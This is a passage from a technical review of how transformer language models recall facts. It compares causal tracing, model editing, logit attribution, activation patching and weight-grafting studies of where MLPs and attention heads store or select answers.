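An MLP can also contribute to the answer while ranking it low, as Lv and colleagues found for the MLP one layer earlier in the same model. It can help by raising the answer's score relative to the other leading candidates, without ranking the answer first among 50,000 words.

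Balogh also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. If those neurons stored the fact, copying their activations should have transferred the first capital to the second prompt. The first capital did not transfer in any of five attempts, and its probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. This is the right kind of test for storage, but, as Balogh acknowledges, five pairs in one layer are too few to support a conclusion.

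Balogh also suggests that ROME's edits change routing decisions instead of stored facts. His evidence doesn't cover those edits, because ROME edits middle layers at the subject's last token and he studied the last layer at the final position. He suggests that middle layers may do more to promote the right answer, since the last layer receives a nearly complete prediction.

### What a successful edit proves

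Many researchers have treated editing as the test of storage, reasoning that if changing certain weights changes a fact, the fact must have been stored there. Hase and Bansal checked whether edits work best where causal tracing places the fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the MLP outputs around that layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They measured an edit's success as the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

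At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success across facts and layers, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and Bansal tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit closely copied the tracing experiment, by training the model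 to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

Hase and Bansal suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. If so, tracing measures where the model carries a fact, while editing measures where a change can alter the output. Hase and Bansal list Dai and colleagues among the many researchers who checked a location by changing the model there. Such a check doesn't show that the same change would fail elsewhere, so it can't show that the location is special.

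Later work supports the distinction but doesn't show that tracing is useless for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing layer by layer in two models that fill in masked words over several steps. Across layers, the tracing and editing results were closely correlated in LLaDA (0.98) but much less so in Dream (0.33). These results are averaged over facts, whereas Hase and Bansal compared individual facts, so a model could show a strong match on one measure and none on the other.

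*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) installed an association that the model did not hold, by writing the new word's output direction into a single unit chosen from the weights. This adds to the doubt about Dai and colleagues' edits, which could also have succeeded in neurons that had never stored the original answer.

Changing the neurons that attribution finds at the final position affects the answer, though not always in the direction that the attribution score suggests. The effects are only partly specific to a fact, because some of these neurons affect many facts and others affect only one wording. No experiment here shows that a handful of these neurons stores a fact. The closest thing to a test of storage is the experiment by Nief and colleagues, who moved the weights of whole MLP layers between models. Their result supports storage in a layer but doesn't show whether a small group of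 its neurons would be enough.

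## Do MLPs at the final position pick the answer or raise a class of answers?

If removing a late MLP layer makes "Ottawa" less likely, the layer may raise "Ottawa" above other capitals, or it may raise all capitals by the same amount. Telling these cases apart also requires measuring the layer's effect on wrong answers such as "Paris" and "Toronto".

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda made this comparison in *Summing Up the Facts*, mainly on Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". They kept only facts for which the model ranked the right answer in its top ten, and the right answer usually came first. For each prompt they also listed wrong answers that fit the relation but not the subject, such as "Pakistan" and "China", and wrong answers that fit the subject but not the relation,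 such as "Paris" and "iron".

### Dividing a score among components

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a word's score at the final position is a sum too:

$$\text{score}(w) \approx \sum_{c} e_w \cdot c$$

Here $c$ runs over the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs at the final position, and $e_w$ is the output matrix's row for word $w$. Direct logit attribution treats each term as that component's contribution to the word's logit, its score before the model converts it into a probability. The formula is approximate because the model also rescales the state before the last step.

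An attention head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it reads. If the head gives token $k$ the weight $\alpha_k$ and transforms its state $x_k$ with the matrix $W$, its contribution to a word is

$$e_w \cdot a = \sum_k \alpha_k \; e_w \cdot W x_k$$

Chughtai and colleagues split each attention head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. Popovič and Färber later adapted this split to trace their probe's decisions to individual words.

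### What heads and MLPs add

Chughtai and colleagues called an attention head a subject head if the subject's tokens accounted for at least ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer as the relation's tokens did. These heads raise the scores of the subject's attributes, often regardless of the question. Some of them still raised "basketball" when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan is from.

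Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and they raise the right answer about as much as other answers that fit the relation. One head in layer 13 did this for both sports and countries. Mixed heads draw on both sources. Of the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% were relation heads and 30% were mixed.

The researchers added up the outputs of all MLP layers at the final position. This sum raised many answers of the right type, but raised the right answer less than the others. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the list of words it raised most began with "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia", and "France" was not in the top fifty. On "England has the capital city of", the list began with "Budapest", "Oslo" and "Birmingham", and "London" was not in the top fifty. The MLPs favoured some sports or countries over others, but these preferences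 were much the same for every subject.

The class can also be broader than the question, since the England list includes Birmingham, which is not a capital. Manchester, Brighton, Leeds and Hull are on the list too, which may mean that a little information about England gets through. But many other entries, such as Winnipeg and Manila, have no connection with England.

Leaving out several components that lowered the score, MLPs supplied the largest share of the right answer's score across the dataset, at 30%, compared with 27% from mixed heads, 24% from relation heads and 18% from subject heads. But a component that adds as much to "Germany" as to "France" doesn't help the model choose between them, so a large share of the score is little evidence of how the model picks the answer.

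The ablation results show the same gap between importance and choice. Later layers can compensate when a component disappears, so Chughtai and colleagues removed only each component's direct contribution to the scores and left the input to later layers unchanged. The table shows how much the model's loss rose:

| Relation | Loss before | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
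|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

A loss of 0.68 means the model gives the right answer a probability of about 51%. Raising that loss by 483% lowers the probability to about 2%. Removing the MLPs' direct contribution therefore leaves the model almost unable to name an athlete's sport, even though that contribution doesn't favour the right sport over others. Without it, the model can give its highest probability to a word that isn't a sport.

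### An example with numbers

Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive if several components each raise the right answer, if they differ in which other words they raise, and if the right answer comes out on top when the model adds them together. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model chooses among four words. The numbers are invented:

| Source | Paris | French | Berlin | the |
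|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MLPs | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total score | 6.5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 89.8% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 0.1% |

The subject heads don't distinguish "Paris" from "French", and the relation heads don't distinguish it from "Berlin". The MLPs raise the score of "Berlin" slightly more than that of "Paris". "Paris" still has the highest total score by a wide margin because it is the only word that gets a higher score for both the subject and the relation.

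Removing the MLPs lowers the probability of "Paris" from 89.8% to 83.9%. It also makes "Berlin" less likely, but raises "French" from 2.7% to 11.4%. The MLPs therefore raise the probability of both "Paris" and a different capital. The attribution method of Dai and colleagues would give a positive score to a neuron responsible for this increase, which could then be mistaken for a knowledge neuron for France.

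Now consider a neuron that performs a lookup. Let $f$ be 1 if the state at the final position identifies France and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 if it identifies the relation "capital". The neuron's activation is

$$\max(0,\; f + c - 1)$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when both "France" and "capital" are present and 0 otherwise. Its output vector adds 4 points to "Paris" and nothing to other capitals. A similar neuron for Germany adds 4 points to "Berlin".

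On a single prompt the two mechanisms can look alike, since both raise "Paris" and both make it less likely when removed. Changing the subject while keeping the relation separates them. Suppose a researcher runs "The capital of Germany is" but replaces the MLP output at the final position with the one saved from the France prompt. In the class-wide version, the heads do the same for Germany as they did for France. In the lookup version, the relation heads add 2 points to each capital, and attention supplies only the country's identity:

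| MLP output in the Germany prompt | Class-wide push: Berlin | Class-wide push: Paris | Lookup: Berlin | Lookup: Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 7 | 3.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Copied from the France prompt | 7 | 3.5 | 2 | 6 |

With a class-wide push the copied output is identical to the original, so nothing changes. With a lookup the answer becomes "Paris".

Even then, the MLP may only be amplifying "Paris" after attention has delivered it, so the researcher would also have to check that the state entering the MLP didn't already favour "Paris".

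### How far the Pythia result reaches

Chughtai and colleagues ran this swap on the sports prompts, replacing the outputs of all MLPs at the final position with those from a prompt about a different athlete. On average the model did no worse, which is good evidence against a lookup in those layers for sports. But they report that the MLPs had a significant indirect effect for some relations, and they did not explain those cases.

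They say that they measured only part of what the MLPs do. Direct logit attribution captures what a layer adds directly to the scores but misses anything the layer writes for later layers to use. For example, a middle-layer MLP might strengthen the signal for "capital" at the final position, and that signal might affect what a later head reads from "Canada". The MLP would then help select "Ottawa" without raising its score directly.

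Adding up all the layers also hides differences between them. Lv and colleagues found neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 small with opposite effects on the answer, so other layers could cancel out one that favours the right answer. The sum shows even less about single neurons, which the researchers themselves expected to cover much narrower categories than whole layers.

Model size also matters. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a head that read only the relation's words still raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had already copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport". When they blocked the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. So information about the subject spreads to more positions in larger models, and contributions that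 look general in a small model may be specific in a larger one. They checked only the heads in other models, so the evidence that MLPs raise a whole class of answers comes only from Pythia-2.8b.

Raising a whole class of answers could also explain why the last layer's ordinary neurons in *Darkness Visible* completed phrases such as "100 degrees" with "C" but did not supply any capital cities. Raising a class is enough to produce the answer only when the class has one or two members.

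### Facts that independent contributions can't separate

The additive account works when exactly one word fits both the subject and the relation. *Summing Up the Facts* uses ten relations, but no two of them cover different facts of the same kind about the same subject, as place of birth and place of death do.

Suppose Anna was born in Paris and died in Berlin, while Ben was born in Berlin and died in Paris. Let a component's preference be the points it gives "Paris" minus the points it gives "Berlin". Write $A$ and $B$ for the preferences that come from Anna and Ben, and $b$ and $d$ for those that come from the relations "born in" and "died in". If the contributions are independent, the model has to satisfy four conditions:

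$$A + b > 0, \qquad A + d < 0, \qquad B + b < 0, \qquad B + d > 0$$

The two conditions for Anna require $b > d$, and the two for Ben require $d > b$. These inequalities can't both hold, so no set of independent contributions answers all four questions correctly.

A model that answers these questions must therefore combine the person with the relation somewhere before the final sum. Attention could do this if the relation determines which attribute a head reads from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found some subject heads whose attention depended on the question, but only a handful, all concerned with countries. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* found a more important effect, since removing what the most relation-sensitive heads brought from the subject made the answer worse. Alternatively, an MLP could combine the person with the relation.

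### MLPs that could do the lookup

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple mathematical construction showing that an MLP can store facts that depend on both subject and relation. Every subject, relation and answer has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The MLP receives the sum of the subject and relation vectors, and each neuron squares the dot product of its weights with that sum.

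For each pair of a subject and an answer, one neuron has an input vector made up of the subject plus every relation that leads from that subject to that answer. Its output vector is the answer. With France and "capital" as the input, the neurons behave as follows:

| Neuron's pair | Match with France | Match with "capital" | Total | Squared | Word it raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Paris |
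| France, Berlin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Berlin |
| Germany, Berlin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Berlin |
| Germany, Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Paris |

"Paris" receives 4 points and "Berlin" 2. In this setting each relation pairs every subject with a different answer and uses every answer once, so every wrong answer receives 2 points, however many there are.

Without the squaring, "Paris" would get 2 points and "Berlin" would get 1 + 1 = 2, so partial matches would count for as much as a complete one. This is the problem that Anna and Ben pose for independent contributions.

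The MLP's width grows with the number of subjects times the number of answers. The full construction uses three neurons for each subject-answer pair, because it can also recover a missing subject or relation. A layer of 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, would therefore be enough for 32 subjects and 32 answers. Huang and colleagues note that fewer neurons are needed if the vectors don't have to be at right angles.

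They also proved that a transformer can learn to use such a memory from few examples. They kept the MLP fixed and trained attention on prompts that gave two subject-answer pairs and asked for the answer to a third subject. The model first had to name the relation and then retrieve the answer. In experiments, eight training sequences were often enough for the model to name the relation with high accuracy. Small models whose MLP had learned the facts by ordinary training developed a similar attention pattern. All these results are for one-layer transformers with artificial facts.

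*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* includes a lookup construction too, with an MLP whose width grows with the number of subjects times the number of relations. Its main constructions put the facts in the subject's embedding instead, and either an MLP or a set of attention heads then does the selecting. In the MLP version, the embedding for France is a stack of blocks, one for each relation. Each block encodes an answer as a list of +1s and −1s. Let $v_\ell$ be the block for relation $\ell$, and let $j$ be the number of the relation in the question. The MLP computes

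$$\sum_{\ell} \Big( \big[\,v_\ell - 2|\ell - j|\,\big]_+ - \big[-v_\ell - 2|\ell - j|\,\big]_+ \Big)$$

The brackets $[\;]_+$ turn negative numbers into zero. For the relation in the question, $\ell = j$, the formula subtracts nothing, and the two brackets together return $v_\ell$ unchanged. For every other relation, it subtracts at least 2 from numbers no larger than 1, so both brackets give zero and that relation's block becomes zero.

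This MLP contains no facts. It needs neurons only for the blocks, and their number grows with the logarithm of the number of subjects. It still outputs "Paris" for France and "Berlin" for Germany, so it would pass the subject swap just as a lookup would. The swap can rule out a class-wide push, but it can't show that the MLP's own weights supply the answer.

A further experiment does distinguish a selector from a lookup. The researchers trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, then froze the MLP, invented new facts and rewrote the subjects' embeddings to encode them. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts, which a table of the old facts could not have done. When the researchers instead kept the embeddings random and fixed during training, so that the weights had to hold the facts, the models could still memorise them but needed larger vectors (at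 least 512 numbers instead of 128 for 16 relations). Training can therefore produce either solution, and it produced the selector when it could change the embeddings.

The same work examined pretrained models only at the subject. Linear probes on the subject's state identified the first token of the answer in 53% to 55% of cases across three models, while always guessing the most common answer was right in 14% to 18%. This suggests that the subject's state contains the information needed to pick the answer, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't show what the MLPs at the final position do with that information.

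### Class features and answer features in a production model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found MLPs both picking the answer and raising a class of answers in a single prompt. They traced how Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons, used it to propose a mechanism, and tested that mechanism on the original model.

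In the proposed mechanism, the word "capital" activates features that promote capitals in general, and "Dallas" activates features for Texas. Both groups feed into features that promote "Austin" in particular. Suppressing the Dallas features hardly changed the general capital features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the general capital features made the model produce words that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

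The features for capitals in general behave like the class-wide push in Pythia, because they stay active without the subject. The features for "Austin" seem more like a lookup, since they depend on both Texas and the class. But an attention head could have already turned Texas into Austin before passing it to them, as a head in GPT-2 small does for some countries. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the substitute is imperfect. They report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes.

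Questions with several right answers give a different kind of evidence that late MLPs can distinguish between members of a class. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied models that list three answers, such as three cities in a country. The MLPs at the last token lowered the scores of answers the model had already given and raised the scores of those still to come. Raising the whole class would have affected both groups equally. Lowering the earlier answers doesn't require stored knowledge, since they are in the prompt, but raising the remaining ones might, if the MLPs raise them more than wrong answers of the same type.

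### When a class-wide push looks like a function

Merullo and colleagues interpreted the late MLP as a function that turns Poland into Warsaw. A class-wide push can produce the same sequence if attention has already supplied the subject along with a small preference for its capital. Suppose an MLP adds 3 points to every capital and takes 1 from every country, whatever the prompt:

| | Poland prompt: before | Poland prompt: after | Germany prompt: before | Germany prompt: after |
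|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Warsaw | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Berlin | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 |

At this MLP, the top word changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" in one prompt and from "Germany" to "Berlin" in the other. The MLP makes a capital the top word, but earlier layers determine which capital. In the Poland prompt, "Warsaw" leads "Berlin" by 2 points both before and after the MLP. A researcher who tracked only the top word would see a country replaced by its capital and miss that this lead was already there.

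The experiments on GPT-2 fit this arithmetic well. Merullo and colleagues in effect ran a subject swap when they reused one prompt's MLP output for other countries, and the class-wide prediction held. The constant shift from countries to capitals that Lv and colleagues found also fits. The main difference from the Pythia result is that the GPT-2 vector also moves the hidden state away from the country.

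In GPT-2 XL, at least one MLP's own update ranked the right answer first in nearly a third of prompts. These extraction events are harder to explain if MLPs only raise a whole class of answers, but some could be luck. Even a fixed vector has a highest-ranked word, so a layer that always ranks "English" first among languages will appear to extract the answer for every English speaker, and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers where this could happen. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for rare answers, so it would help to know how often the MLPs extract those.

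The margin between the right answer's score and the average score of other answers of its type would be a better measure than the top word. A class-wide push leaves this margin unchanged, while a lookup, a selector or an amplifier increases it. Researchers could calculate the margin before and after each MLP without intervening, then use the subject swap on the layers where it grows.

The weight-swapping experiment by Nief and colleagues is also consistent with the MLP raising a class of answers. Recall at the last token needed final-layer MLP weights from a model trained on the relation, but an MLP has to learn both which answers suit a new relation and which answer belongs to each subject. Swapping in weights from a model trained on the same relation with different facts would test which of these mattered. If those weights worked equally well, the layer would have learned only the class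 of answers.

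## How much recall happens after the relation is known?

Under enrichment, the relation only selects a fact the model has already retrieved, whereas under late lookup it helps retrieve the fact. A model could do both, so researchers have tried to measure how much recall depends on each.

Estimates differ partly because studies count different things as recall. Geva and colleagues counted extraction events. Other researchers copy a state from one prompt to another and check whether the answer changes, or look for the weights a model needs to express a fact. A layer can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a layer that brings "Canada" to the final position may determine the answer without containing "Ottawa".

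### When the relation and the subject take control

Agarwal measured timing. The experiments copied the state at the final position from a donor prompt into a receiving prompt, at every second layer, and recorded which answer the model gave. They covered two Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5-3B and Microsoft's Phi-2, which have between about 3 and 8 billion parameters. There were three main tests, shown here with the receiving prompt "The capital of France is":

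| Test | Donor prompt asks for | Answer if the transfer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Relation transfer | France's language | "French" |
| Entity transfer | Japan's capital | "Tokyo" |
| Wrong-entity control | Japan's language | "French" |

In the relation-transfer test, the model could output "French" either because the copied state carried a request for a language, which the model then applied to France, or because the state already contained "French". The wrong-entity control distinguishes these explanations by using a donor prompt about Japan. If the state carried a finished answer, the model would output "Japanese". At the layer where the control worked best in each model, the model gave the equivalent of "French" in 79% to 86% of cases and the equivalent of "Japanese" in at most 11%. The copied state therefore carried the relation and little about the donor's subject.

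Every template names the relation before the subject, so the model processed "France" after reading "capital" and without seeing "language". It could still supply "French". Therefore, the early layers at "France" can't have fetched only the capital, unless a later layer looked up the language. However, the success rates are averages over six pairs of relations. Only two of the eight kinds of prompt concern countries, and most of the others ask for word forms, such as the past tense of a verb, so the rate for countries alone may differ.

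Agarwal defined the onset of control as the first tested layer at which a transfer succeeds more than 40% of the time and still does so at the next tested layer:

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap | Gap with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

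Relation transfer began at an earlier layer than entity transfer in every model, at every cut-off from 20% to 50%. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on the cut-off. Relation transfer rises gradually through the layers, so a slightly higher cut-off moves its onset in Llama-3.2-3B from layer 6 to layer 14. Entity transfer rises steeply, so its onset hardly moves.

Agarwal also tested whether the relation or the subject had more influence by copying a state that differed in both. "French" won in the middle layers and "Japanese" in the late ones, with the switch near the entity onset. This agrees with the wrong-entity control but adds little independent support, because the two tests appear to use the same kind of donor and receiving prompt. More independent evidence comes from a steering experiment that added a vector to the final state. The vector represented the difference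 between two relations or two subjects. In the middle layers, relation vectors produced the intended answer in 62% to 77% of cases and subject vectors in 1% to 25%. In the late layers, subject vectors did so in 43% to 95% of cases.

Agarwal found that swapping the state at the subject's own token in the early layers changed nearly every answer. The model therefore had information about the subject before the late entity onset, but that information did not yet control the final position.

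The layer where entity transfer starts to work also doesn't show when information about the subject starts to reach the final position. After a swap at layer 12, later layers can still get information from "France" in the receiving prompt, which may override anything the copied state held about Japan. Entity transfer therefore works only once most of the subject information has reached the final position. By then, the final state may already contain the answer. In the last layers, even states copied from unrelated prompts determined the output in more than 90% of cases.

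Both accounts of recall are consistent with the relation reaching the final position before information from the subject does. If attention reads the answer from "France", the final position needs the relation first to determine which attribute to copy. If late MLPs look up the answer, attention brings the identity of France to a position that already encodes the relation.

Entity transfer can't distinguish the two accounts either. Suppose a researcher copies the final-position state at layer 20 from a prompt about Japan's capital into one about France's. The model would answer "Tokyo" if the state already contained "Tokyo", but also if it contained only "Japan" and "capital" and the remaining layers retrieved "Tokyo".

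A more informative measurement would compare the entity onset with the layer at which the answer starts to rank above other answers of its type in the final state. If the entity onset comes several layers earlier, the model probably retrieves the answer in the layers between.

### Grafting weights position by position

Nief and colleagues tested whether the weights at a given position need to have learned the fact, which copying states can't show. They fine-tuned a model on new facts and kept a copy of the original. They ran a test sentence through the network one token at a time, using either the original or the fine-tuned weights for each token. Later tokens could still attend to earlier ones as usual. This method, called dynamic weight grafting, changes the computation at a position without overwriting the information that arrives there.

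The researchers built three datasets of facts about films and their casts, generating 1,000 records for each and turning them into about 10,000 short training texts. One dataset put real actors in invented films, another put invented actors in invented films, and the third shuffled the casts of real films. A typical test sentence was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", which the model had to complete with the co-star from training. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

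They tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The general pattern was:

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Near zero |
| The first actor's name | Good in some cases, with the strongest pathway in GPT-2 XL |
| The last token | Strong in Gemma and Llama, weak in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| The first actor's name and the last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model |
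| Everything except those two | Near zero |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero, but much higher in GPT-2 XL |

Nief and colleagues call the pathway at the actor's name "enrichment" and the one at the last token "recall". Enrichment is enough by itself when the fine-tuned weights add the co-star to the state at "Brad Pitt" and the original weights at the last token can extract it. The original model had never seen the invented film, so it must have a general way of extracting such facts.

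The recall pathway is the clearest evidence of query-dependent retrieval. When only the last token has fine-tuned weights, "Brad Pitt" and "starred in a movie" are processed with the original weights, which don't encode the invented cast, so the state at his name can't contain the co-star. The fact has to come from the fine-tuned weights at the last token, which receive both the actor and the relation. In Gemma, this pathway alone reached 53% accuracy.

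That figure depends on a generous measure, which doesn't require the right name to be the most likely next token. The paper lists five randomly chosen outputs from Gemma with only the last token grafted. The right name ranked first in one, second in another, and fourth and fifth in two more. In one of those last two, "John" had a probability of 90% and the right name had less than 1%. In the remaining output, the right name wasn't in the top ten. The pattern was the same when the researchers required the right name to rank first, but each pathway was weaker by itself.

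Grafts at the actor's name and the last token together were nearly enough in all four models, but grafts at all the other positions combined were not. At least for these sentences, this rules out a major third route that uses neither position. It is less clear why the grafts failed without the last token in three of the models. The original weights at the last token may be unable to recall the fact, or they may not have learned to answer this kind of sentence with an actor's name. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by putting weights trained on the fact at the actor's name, and weights trained on similar sentences about other actors at the last token.

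The difference between models remains unexplained. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, which could extract facts about a name even when the state at that name has not been enriched. They also suggest that GPT-2 XL's strong enrichment pathway may come from having more layers (48, compared with 32 in Pythia, 18 in Gemma and 16 in Llama). The models also differ in their activation functions, position encodings and training data, so four models are too few to tell which difference matters.

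### The weights behind late recall

Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to find out which weights at the last token hold the fact. They trained one model on sentences such as "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage", always in that order, and another on both orders. The first model learned the actors' names and the form of the sentence, but not the reversed facts. They then copied selected weights at the last token from the second model into the first.

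In Gemma and Llama, most of the recall ability came from the MLPs in the last quarter of the network and from attention's output matrix, which turns what the heads have read into an update to the residual stream. The weights that determine which positions attention reads from made little difference, since both models had already learned to attend to the name in such sentences. Using the MLPs without the output matrix lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

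The researchers think the output matrix learns to write a signal that triggers the right lookup in the late MLPs. This is plausible, because an MLP neuron at the last token can respond to "Nicolas Cage" only through what attention writes there. But the output matrix could hold some of the facts itself. Geva and colleagues and Elhelo and Geva found that the copying weights of some heads link particular subjects to their answers. Grafting the output matrix and the late MLPs together can't show how much each stores.

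The design does help show whether late MLPs only raise the probability of a whole class of answers. The receiving model had already learned that an actor's name comes next. Making all actors more likely would rarely put the right one among the top five, because the training data involves hundreds of them. The grafted weights must therefore have carried information about particular pairs of actors, though some of it may have been in the output matrix rather than the MLPs.

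The graft mentioned earlier took the output matrix, as well as the late MLPs, from the model trained on the tested facts, while its attention weights were not trained on those facts. When the researchers added attention weights at the first actor's name from a model trained on similar sentences about other actors, accuracy was 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Using that model's MLPs at the name instead was no better than grafting only at the last token. So attention at the name helps prepare it for late recall, even if the weights there were not trained on the fact.

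These results are compatible with those of Geva and colleagues, who found that attention extracted the answer far more often than MLPs did and that blocking attention was very damaging, because knockout and grafting measure different things. Suppose a late MLP stores a fact about Canada and attention only delivers the word "Canada" to it. Blocking attention would destroy the answer even though attention stored nothing. Grafting leaves the delivery in place and tests which weights need to have learned the fact. Attention is therefore necessary for transport, while the late MLPs are important for storage.

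However, this doesn't explain the extraction rates. Attention's update to the final position often ranked the answer first, so in those cases it carried more than the subject's identity. The most likely reason for the remaining difference is that Geva and colleagues studied facts from pretraining, while Nief and colleagues studied facts the models had just learned from ten templates each.

When the same experiment used a learning rate ten times lower and mixed in ordinary text, each pathway alone was weaker, but the overall pattern was the same. Nief's online summary, *localizing finetuned information in transformers*, describes a test on more natural text. Gemma was trained on Wikipedia articles about twenty films released after the model, along with five rewritten versions of each article. The two positions together again nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, while each pathway alone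 recovered only part of its performance.

Grafting is hard to apply to a fact such as Canada's capital because it needs a second copy of the model that lacks the fact but is otherwise very similar. One option would be to take a model with public pretraining checkpoints, such as Pythia, and graft weights from a checkpoint that knows the fact into an earlier one that doesn't. But the checkpoints would also differ in everything else the model learned in between, so a failed graft would be hard to interpret.

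### Models that recognise the subject late

Vision-language models offer a natural experiment on how language models recall facts learned in pretraining. Many of them attach an image encoder to an existing language model. Suppose a user shows such a model a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which country it is in. The language model may be able to answer when given the glacier's name, but with a photograph it first has to identify the glacier. If it does so only in the middle layers, the early MLPs have already run without the glacier's identity as input.

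*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 vision-language models' answers about pictures with answers to the same questions in text. For models built on a separate language model, that language model answered the text questions. The study excluded questions for which the vision-language model misidentified the subject, so the comparison measures recall rather than recognition. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures, though some gaps were only a few points.

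They then examined five models in more detail. In the text models, they found two sites that mattered for recall: early layers at the name, and middle to late layers at the last token. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 questions, and whether the early site was also active when the model saw a picture:

| Vision-language model | Name in text | Picture | Early site active with a picture | Name in text, step-by-step reasoning | Picture, step-by-step reasoning |
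|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | No | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | No | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | No | 46% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | Yes | 41% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | Yes | 35% | 43% |

The three LLaVA models, which had no active early site, lost 36% to 44% of their text models' accuracy. This suggests that the early MLPs help to recall pretraining facts and that later layers can't fully replace them. But the LLaVA models still answered more than half as many questions correctly as their text models did. Unless they could guess many of those answers, they seem to have recalled the facts without early processing of the subject's name, perhaps through a late lookup.

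To test the explanation more directly, Venhoff and colleagues took the text model's early MLP outputs at the subject's name and inserted them into the vision-language model. For each LLaVA model, they used 100 questions that the text model had answered correctly and the vision-language model had not. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. The early MLPs therefore account for part of the gap, but most of it remained. As with other patches at the subject, the inserted outputs might contain "Argentina" or only identify the glacier for later layers.

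The researchers tried back-patching, which copies states at the image's tokens from later layers into earlier ones. This should let the early MLPs process the subject again after the model has recognised it. Back-patching corrected only 13% of the answers, fewer than random insertion did. We would expect it to do better if late recognition were the whole problem, but the copied states may have come from layers too early for the model to have recognised the subject.

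The evidence that recognition comes late is also indirect. Venhoff and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the pictured object from each layer's states. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle to late layers, while in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL they did well throughout. But the probes used the average state over the question's tokens, not the image's. The LLaVA results could therefore mean that the model recognised the object late, or that it recognised the object earlier and passed the information to the question's tokens late.

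Step-by-step reasoning lets a model write down the subject's name before it answers, so the early layers can process the name as text. This closed more than half of the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B but did nothing for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had almost no gap, by 15 points. Reasoning must therefore help in other ways too, so the improvement isn't good evidence for late recognition.

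### A late retrieval site that the tracing window created

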